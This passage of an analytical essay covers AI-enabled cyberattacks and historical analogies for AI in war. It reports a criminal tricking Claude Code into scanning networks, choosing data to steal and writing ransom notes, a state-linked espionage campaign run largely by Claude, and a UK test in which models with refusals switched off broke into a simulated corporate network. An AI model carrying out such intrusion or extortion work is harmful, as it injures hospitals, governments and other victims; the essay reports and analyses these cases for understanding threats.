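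In the summer of 2025 one criminal gave most of these jobs to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal stole their data and threatened to publish it unless they paid between $75,000 and $500,000. Claude looked for ways into their systems, helped choose which files to take, studied the victims' finances to work out what they could afford, and wrote ransom notes based on those estimates. The criminal had falsely told Claude that this was authorised security testing. Anthropic did not say how many victims paid.

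Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation by a group that the company linked to the Chinese state. The hackers went after about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign by Anthropic's estimate. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours. But Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

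Security researchers questioned how much this account proved. Kevin Beaumont, quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, pointed out that the techniques were all standard and that Anthropic had published no technical traces for defenders to look for. Anthropic replied that it had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, asked which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had intervened. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that Claude's false reports might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

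The figure of 80 to 90 percent also leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people had done. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. If a criminal gang could replace ten people with one, its chance of keeping a plot secret would rise from 60 to 95 percent on the assumptions used above.

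Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop, summarising the report, wrote that AI had removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also question, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, whether an attacker's technical sophistication is still a good guide to the danger. People are still needed, however. The security research team Unit 42 described a campaign in which the Chinese model DeepSeek searched for targets and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from manual work.

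Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Late that month, an attack disrupted online services at the government department that pays benefits and pensions. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the investigation is not finished. Some services were still offline a week later, but payments continued. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC believes the recent wave of attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, but was faster, more persistent and cheaper than earlier attacks.

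### The Zero Energy tests

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building to test whether models can break into a well-secured system by themselves. The models had to take administrative control of the part of the network used for research. AISI had planted a route for models to find in earlier tests, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the numbers of runs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

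| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, AISI reported that the best model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, had solved a smaller, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts. The Astra models also did something new in these tests by forming hypotheses about the systems they encountered, running experiments to check those hypotheses and building their own tools.

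Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. According to AISI, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. Some Windows protections were off, the software lacked the latest security updates, and the network was small and had no real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the network may still have been more secure than many real company networks.

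The tests' most important omission was an active defence. Automatic protection ran on individual computers, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or shut intruders out. Faster attacks are also harder to stop, because defenders have less time to notice them. The tests contain no evidence about detection, but suppose for illustration that a security team has a 10 percent chance each hour of noticing and expelling an intruder. A 42.6-hour attack would then go undetected about 1 percent of the time, and a 15.4-hour attack about 20 percent of the time. At $168 per attempt, a criminal who tried the faster attack on many companies would still pay less than $900 per success on average.

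Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Results were also mixed in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, but neither model solved any in the top category.

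### Does access to a network give coercive power?

A hacker who breaks into a network to coerce its owner still has to get the owner to comply. In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that the victim must understand the demand, believe the threat, expect to lose less by giving in than by resisting, and trust that giving in will stop the harm. They conclude that cyberattacks alone are a weak way to coerce a state, though such attacks can add to other kinds of pressure.

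Ordinary extortion can meet most of these conditions. The demand is a sum of money, the criminal can prove the theft by showing a few files, and paying may cost less than a week of lost business. It is harder for the victim to trust that paying will end the threat, because stolen data can be copied. In 2024 hackers stole data from the American company Change Healthcare, and its owner paid a ransom of $22 million. A second gang then said it had the same data and demanded more.

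Political demands are much harder to enforce. In 2022 the criminal gang Conti crippled many of Costa Rica's government services. It demanded $10 million, then $20 million, and called on Costa Ricans to overthrow their government. The president declared a national emergency and refused to pay. A company can treat a ransom as a business expense, but a government that gives in may lose its authority and encourage other gangs to attack. It can also send police, spies and allies after the attackers.

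States have had trouble with this kind of coercion too. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues that when hackers increase the speed of an operation, the damage it does or their control over its effects, they usually lose some of the other two. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers after months of preparation, and engineers restored it within hours. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, did far more damage, but it also spread around the world and hit companies in Russia.

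AI could make this trade-off less severe. Much of the preparation is studying an unfamiliar system without being noticed, and the Astra models did the studying in hours. Controlling the effects would be harder to automate, because a model would have to predict what happens when part of a power grid or a hospital stops working, and nobody can safely practise on real ones.

Cyberattacks have also killed very few people. After hackers disrupted blood testing in London in 2024, a hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Attacks on many hospitals at once could kill more, but staff can postpone operations, move patients and use paper records. Hacking is therefore much better suited to taking money from many victims than to killing people or changing a government's policy. A thief can target the companies that are easiest to break into, while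 someone who wants a particular government to release prisoners has to defeat that government's defences. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but very likely to make them faster and more efficient.

### Defenders use the same models

A company can also pay a few hundred dollars to have a model attack its network, then fix the flaws it finds. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This matters because defenders have to find a flaw before they can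 fix it. Exploits help defenders decide which flaws to fix first, but they help attackers more.

Defenders also have the source code and plans of their own networks, and they don't have to hide. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes work on using the strongest models to protect British government systems, partly because simulated networks are a limited guide to real ones. But an attacker needs only one weakness that everyone else has overlooked. A model may find it in an afternoon, while repairing it may mean taking a hospital's scanner out of service or replacing a program that nobody has maintained for years. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. Where they can't, finding more flaws mostly adds to the backlog of repairs.

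The time defenders have to prepare depends partly on who controls the best models. Anthropic could ban the extortionist and the spies because they were using its service. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and no company monitors what they do with it. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Haigh expects open models comparable to the Astra models during 2027. A large bank can use the time until then to repair its systems, but a small clinic with outdated computers and no security staff probably can't.

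## Historical comparisons and what each one predicts

Forecasters can find a historical precedent to support almost any view of AI. Tractors replaced horses, railways made armies larger, and clerks with timetables helped carry out the Holocaust. People who expect slow change often compare AI with electricity, while people who fear a catastrophe often compare it with the atomic bomb. These two comparisons lead to very different predictions, some of which can already be checked against recent wars.

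### What makes a comparison informative

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth in many ways. They orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But turning on an axis does not produce life, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses Reid's argument as an example of a comparison that gives its conclusion very weak support.

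The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter standard in 1966. The features that two things share must be causally connected to the feature someone wants to predict, and the two things must not differ in any way essential to that connection. For example, physicists learned a lot by treating heat as a fluid, until they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Hesse's standard too strict, because people sometimes make good predictions before anyone understands the cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as colour and a crooked path. He predicted that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. He could not explain why, but an experiment could have shown the prediction to be false, and he called for one.

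AI and electricity both have thousands of uses. This similarity helps predict how fast armies will adopt AI only if having so many uses was what made them slow to adopt electricity. The comparison also has to lead to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as "armies will employ fewer intelligence analysts in 2035 than in 2025", rather than one as vague as "AI will transform war".

### Electricity

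The political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a weapon. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, which keep improving for decades, spread to most industries, and give their full benefit only after people change other things to suit them.

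*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) studies how electricity changed armed forces between the mid-nineteenth century and the First World War. Electricity gave them searchlights, telephones, radio and electric systems for aiming and firing guns. It also helped factories produce far more weapons. Many people at the time had expected electric super-weapons. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from afar and make guns obsolete.

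Adopting new technology took a long time. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to do so fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. Skilled people were also scarce. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

Ding and Dafoe argue that these difficulties favoured countries with a large electrical industry. Russia's military sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers, but this could not make up for a weak civilian industry. In 1914 Russia suffered a disastrous defeat at Tannenberg, where one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and the Germans could listen to its radio orders.

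Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any theory about electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a new technology with few uses outside war. Russia did much better with them. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships during the war, and one class of Russian submarine sank eight in 1916 and 1917. The check is useful, but it involves only two countries and a few dozen ships.

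Ding and Dafoe infer that AI's main military effects will come from communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, not from a few new weapons. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, these effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe expect armies that can draw on many ordinary AI engineers to keep their lead, and disagree with Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armies.

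The comparison is weakest on timing. Factories got the most from electricity only after replacing one central engine with a separate motor for each machine, which often meant rebuilding. AI can run on computers that an organisation already owns or rents, and AI agents can write much of the software that connects it to older systems. But an admiral who dislikes losing authority can still delay adoption, and copying an AI system doesn't supply data that an army lacks.

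### Nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. It rejects the comparison between AI and electricity, and treats nuclear, chemical and biological technology as more instructive because they also have civilian uses and can cause catastrophes. The leaders of Google DeepMind and OpenAI have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history.

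Nuclear weapons spread through politics and strategy very differently from electricity. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb less than seven years later. The project employed about 130,000 people at its height, but one aircrew could destroy a city with a single bomb. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. They have avoided all-out war with one another, at least partly because it would do them so much damage.

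Few countries have nuclear weapons, partly because the weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be counted. IAEA inspectors visit civilian reactors and other sites to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML.

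Chips are harder to control than uranium. They give off no radiation, and smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China. More importantly, once someone has trained a model, anyone with a copy can run it on far fewer chips than training it required. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel. Some researchers think tracking chips could make an AI treaty about as easy to verify as nuclear agreements. That may be true for the largest training projects, but tracking chips would do little to stop a police force from using a model that is free to download.

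Deterrence is a problem too. A country can show that it has a bomb by testing one, which removes some of the private information that, in Fearon's account, can cause wars. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that claims about military AI are much harder to prove, partly because people may secretly be doing some of the work credited to the AI. AI therefore adds to this private information.

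AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI depends on how good it is. A language model from 2023 would not frighten an enemy today, though a bomb from 1945 still would. This could change if superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting advantage. Early leads have also been much shorter in AI than in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American test, while open-weight models in 2026 were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

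Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American superiority and rejected it. Anyone who proposes a worldwide limit on AI while their own country is ahead should expect the same objection. This lesson applies to AI because it depends on rivalry between countries, which AI also involves, rather than on the physics of uranium.

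CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* argues that AI's dangers are more like nuclear winter, the long cold that smoke from burning cities might cause, than like nuclear explosions. Someone who pictures an explosion will look for a single act to prevent, and may overlook damage that builds up slowly, such as people's loss of political influence.

### Gunpowder and the stirrup

In October 1945 George Orwell suggested that power tends to belong to a few when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called muskets and rifles democratic weapons, and tanks and bombers tyrannical ones.

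Gunpowder shows how hard this rule is to apply, because it produced weapons of both kinds. Kings could afford siege cannon and most nobles could not, so castles gave rebellious lords less protection. But a musket let a commoner with a few weeks' training kill an expensively armoured knight. Both changes were slow. Europeans were using guns by the 1320s, but cannon did not regularly break strong walls until more than a century later, and engineers then designed lower, thicker ones.

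Armies that used gunpowder grew, but in Onorato and colleagues' data, the share of people serving hardly changed between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Those data begin too late to cover gunpowder's arrival. Gunpowder's political effects varied even more. Prussia's absolute monarchs and the Dutch Republic both armed their soldiers with muskets. In Japan, warlords used guns to unify the country, then confiscated weapons from the peasants.

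Orwell's rule gives no single answer for AI either, because large data centres resemble siege cannon, while cheap drones and downloadable models resemble muskets. Muskets also differ from autonomous drones because each musket needed someone to carry it, so a ruler who wanted 50,000 muskets in the field had to find 50,000 people willing to serve or afraid to refuse. A ruler with 50,000 autonomous drones would need far fewer people, so cheap weapons would not give ordinary people the political power Orwell had in mind.

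The historian Lynn White's 1962 argument about the stirrup is the best-known attempt to explain a whole society by one military invention. He claimed that the stirrup let a horseman charge with a lance without falling off. The horse supplied the force of the blow, he wrote, and the rider's hand "merely guided it" (quoted in Tedium, 2022). He thought that Frankish rulers of the eighth century wanted such horsemen and gave them land to pay for horses and armour in return for military service. In his view, this arrangement became feudalism.

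White's argument that stirrups caused feudalism resembles many forecasts about AI. In both, a new technology changes how people fight, a small elite controls the new way of fighting, and society reorganises around that elite. White's argument was soon discredited. KPU's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* describes how Peter Sawyer accused White of "technical determinism", and how articles by Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach in 1970 largely demolished the evidence. Gans (2002), in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, concludes that stirrups did not cause feudalism, and that they were useful to charging horsemen but not necessary.

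White's theory also implies that other societies with stirrups should have changed similarly. Chinese riders had them by the fourth century and Byzantine cavalry by about 600, but nothing like the Frankish system followed in either place. White wrote that an invention opens a door but does not force anyone to go through it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites the historian Alex Roland's similar argument that people can resist the development of military technology.

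If automated armies and dictatorships spread in the same decades, the timing alone won't prove that one caused the other. Researchers would have to compare countries that adopted the same systems under different laws, as historians compared societies that adopted the stirrup to test whether it led to feudalism.

### The revolution in military affairs

In the 1980s, Soviet theorists worried that American sensors and guided weapons would make their large tank armies obsolete. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, developed their idea into the "revolution in military affairs" (RMA). An RMA is a change in technology, tactics and organisation so great that older ways of fighting stop working. Iraq's quick defeat in 1991 seemed to confirm that one had begun. Enthusiasts predicted that technology would lift the "fog of war" and that smaller, lighter forces could win.

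Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution was sceptical. In 2000 he forecast how much 29 military technologies would improve by 2020, and he graded the results in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018). In his ratings, "moderate" means improvements of at most a few tens of percent, "high" means roughly 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" means being able to do important things that were impossible before.

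| Amount of change | Forecast in 2000 | Assessment in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 3 |
| High | 8 | 2 |
| Moderate | 19 | 24 |

The enthusiasts had expected many technologies to improve as fast as computers, but most did not. Physics also ruled out some of their hopes. Sensors could not make the oceans transparent, for example, because light and radio waves do not travel far through water. By O'Hanlon's own assessment, all eight of his "high" forecasts were wrong. Seven of those technologies improved less than he expected, and robotics improved more. He thinks he underestimated robotics because he looked at each technology separately and missed what people could do by combining them. He also failed to foresee how much computers would expose armed forces to hacking. Both mistakes are relevant to AI, which people mostly use in combination with other things.

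Guided weapons did improve. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich reported in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2003) that they had risen from 7 percent of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991 to about 70 percent in the 2003 invasion. Planning an air strike, which had taken days, sometimes took minutes. But he warned that the Americans had beaten weak opponents who fought in familiar ways.

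The occupation of Iraq tested the RMA prediction about troop numbers. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told the Senate that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, called such estimates "wildly off the mark". American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, but then faced years of insurgency. About 170,000 American troops were still in Iraq in late 2007, and nearly 4,500 had died there by the end of 2011. In Afghanistan the Taliban returned to power in 2021, after 20 years of war.

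In Iraq and Afghanistan, sensors could find tanks but could not distinguish insurgents from shopkeepers. This part of the failure may not recur with AI, which is good at matching faces, translating calls and tracing contacts. But many Iraqis and Afghans also refused to accept governments that foreign armies had helped to install, and being able to identify everyone would not have solved that problem.

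The National Interest's *Nothing New* argues that claims about swarms of intelligent machines repeat the old argument about a "revolution in military affairs". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defends Andrew Marshall's original idea that new technology brings such a revolution only when armies reorganise to use it. Before the Second World War, for instance, Japan and the United States both had modern aircraft carriers, but the Americans gained more by organising their navy around them. CSET found that neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces around AI. Ukraine has since created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, which suggests that a country fighting for survival reorganises faster.

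### The predictions side by side

The table gives the main prediction that follows from each comparison if AI has similar effects. Some entries are inferences, because few people who use these comparisons discuss all four questions.

| Comparison | Speed of adoption | People needed | Who gains power | Cost of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Decades | More technicians, spread through every branch | Countries with a strong civilian industry | Larger wars, because factories can supply more weapons |
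| Nuclear weapons | A few years after the breakthrough | Many to build, very few to use | A handful of states | So high that owners avoid fighting each other |
| Gunpowder | A century or more | Large numbers with little training | Rulers who can afford cannon, and sometimes armed commoners | Higher, with long sieges |
| Stirrup, in White's theory | Within a few decades | A small, expensive elite | The elite that owns the weapons | High for each fighter |
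| 1990s RMA | One or two decades | Far fewer soldiers | The most advanced armed forces, especially America's | Low, because wars are short |

The wars of 2022 to 2026 do not match any single row of the table. The electricity comparison seems to predict too slow a pace for targeting software, since Maven went from first experiments to large-scale wartime use in under nine years. Ding and Dafoe could fairly reply that navies also had electric searchlights long before electricity changed the whole force, but that makes their timetable almost impossible to test before the 2040s. Their prediction about where the effects would appear has been more accurate, since Maven mostly speeds up intelligence and planning.

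The RMA's prediction about people has failed again in Ukraine, which is still short of infantry. But drones are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because remotely piloted drones replaced soldiers' physical presence more than their thinking. In a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre said people were still piloting most of Ukraine's and Russia's drones remotely.

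Power has spread more widely than the nuclear comparison implies, because many countries have military drones and criminals can rent capable AI models. AI has also not made war too damaging to start. The attack on Iran began like a success for the revolution in military affairs (RMA) but turned into a war without a decisive result, much as the invasion of Iraq did.

### Using several comparisons at once

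No single precedent fits, so some recent work combines several. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI's dangers with those of nuclear technology, its economic effects with those of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread with that of personal computers, the internet and smartphones. Makrehchi concludes that AI will be manageable in most respects but could still cause a catastrophe. That is a sensible basis for planning, but it is hard to imagine an outcome that would prove it wrong.

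Combining historical comparisons is more useful when it leads to a prediction that none of them would give alone. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the fear of catastrophe in a nuclear arms race with the rush to be first in a patent race. In this model, spending more on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. The danger is especially high between close rivals.

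Another approach is to divide war into parts and look for the right model for each. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes one result, in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as effective as a drone.

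The result follows from a formula that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, a side's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win narrowly. But if the aircraft fight one against one, their numbers are not squared, and the jets win easily, by 2,700 to 950. A swarm therefore needs enough range and coordination to concentrate its fire. AI could coordinate the swarm, but cheap drones may not have enough range.

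*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) takes the division further by recommending that people name the particular system they mean. This is good advice for historical comparisons, because a program that schedules repairs may well spread like electricity, while a model that can disable another country's power grid has more in common with a secret weapon.

### Is there any precedent?

Some people think all these comparisons fail because, in each case, people still had to do the thinking. Electricity, gunpowder and guided bombs changed what people could do, but good planners, analysts and officers remained scarce. If machines can think too, they argue, experience from those cases no longer applies. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre describes an extreme version of this, a "singularity" in warfare, when battles move too fast for people to keep up.

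The argument is right about some predictions and wrong about others. Electricity increased armies' need for trained people because only people could install and repair it. If AI agents can do such work, there is no longer a reason to predict that armies will need more technicians, and that prediction fails Hesse's test. But nuclear deterrence depends on cities being easy to destroy, which is still true, and not on a shortage of thinkers. Enemies will also still hide, deceive and adapt, whether people or machines do their planning.

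Makrehchi notes that past upheavals, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, all eventually became manageable. That is only mildly reassuring, because no one would have survived to write the history if one of them had not. His five tests for whether AI is breaking the pattern are more useful, and so far the results are mixed. AI's progress still follows fairly steady trends and computing power still limits it, both of which suggest continuity. AI has sped up AI research, but mostly by helping people, so it does not yet meet the test of improving itself without human oversight. Institutions look less able to keep up, as the slow UN talks on autonomous weapons suggest.

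The claim that AI has no precedent becomes a prediction only when someone specifies what should happen differently. One difference could be in the size of military headquarters, which kept growing after the adoption of radios and computers. If AI is different, headquarters staff should shrink while planning more operations. The US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises are early evidence of this, but their results may not hold in war.

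The closest precedent for the question of consent may be the mamluks, whom medieval Egypt's sultans bought as boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea and trained as soldiers. The mamluks had no relatives in an Egyptian crowd, so they had little reason to spare it, and the sultans depended less on their subjects' willingness to fight. In 1250 the mamluks killed the new sultan and took power, and they ruled Egypt until 1517. Machines would also have no ties to the population, so a government that replaces its soldiers with them might likewise have less to fear from its people but more to fear from whoever controls the machines.
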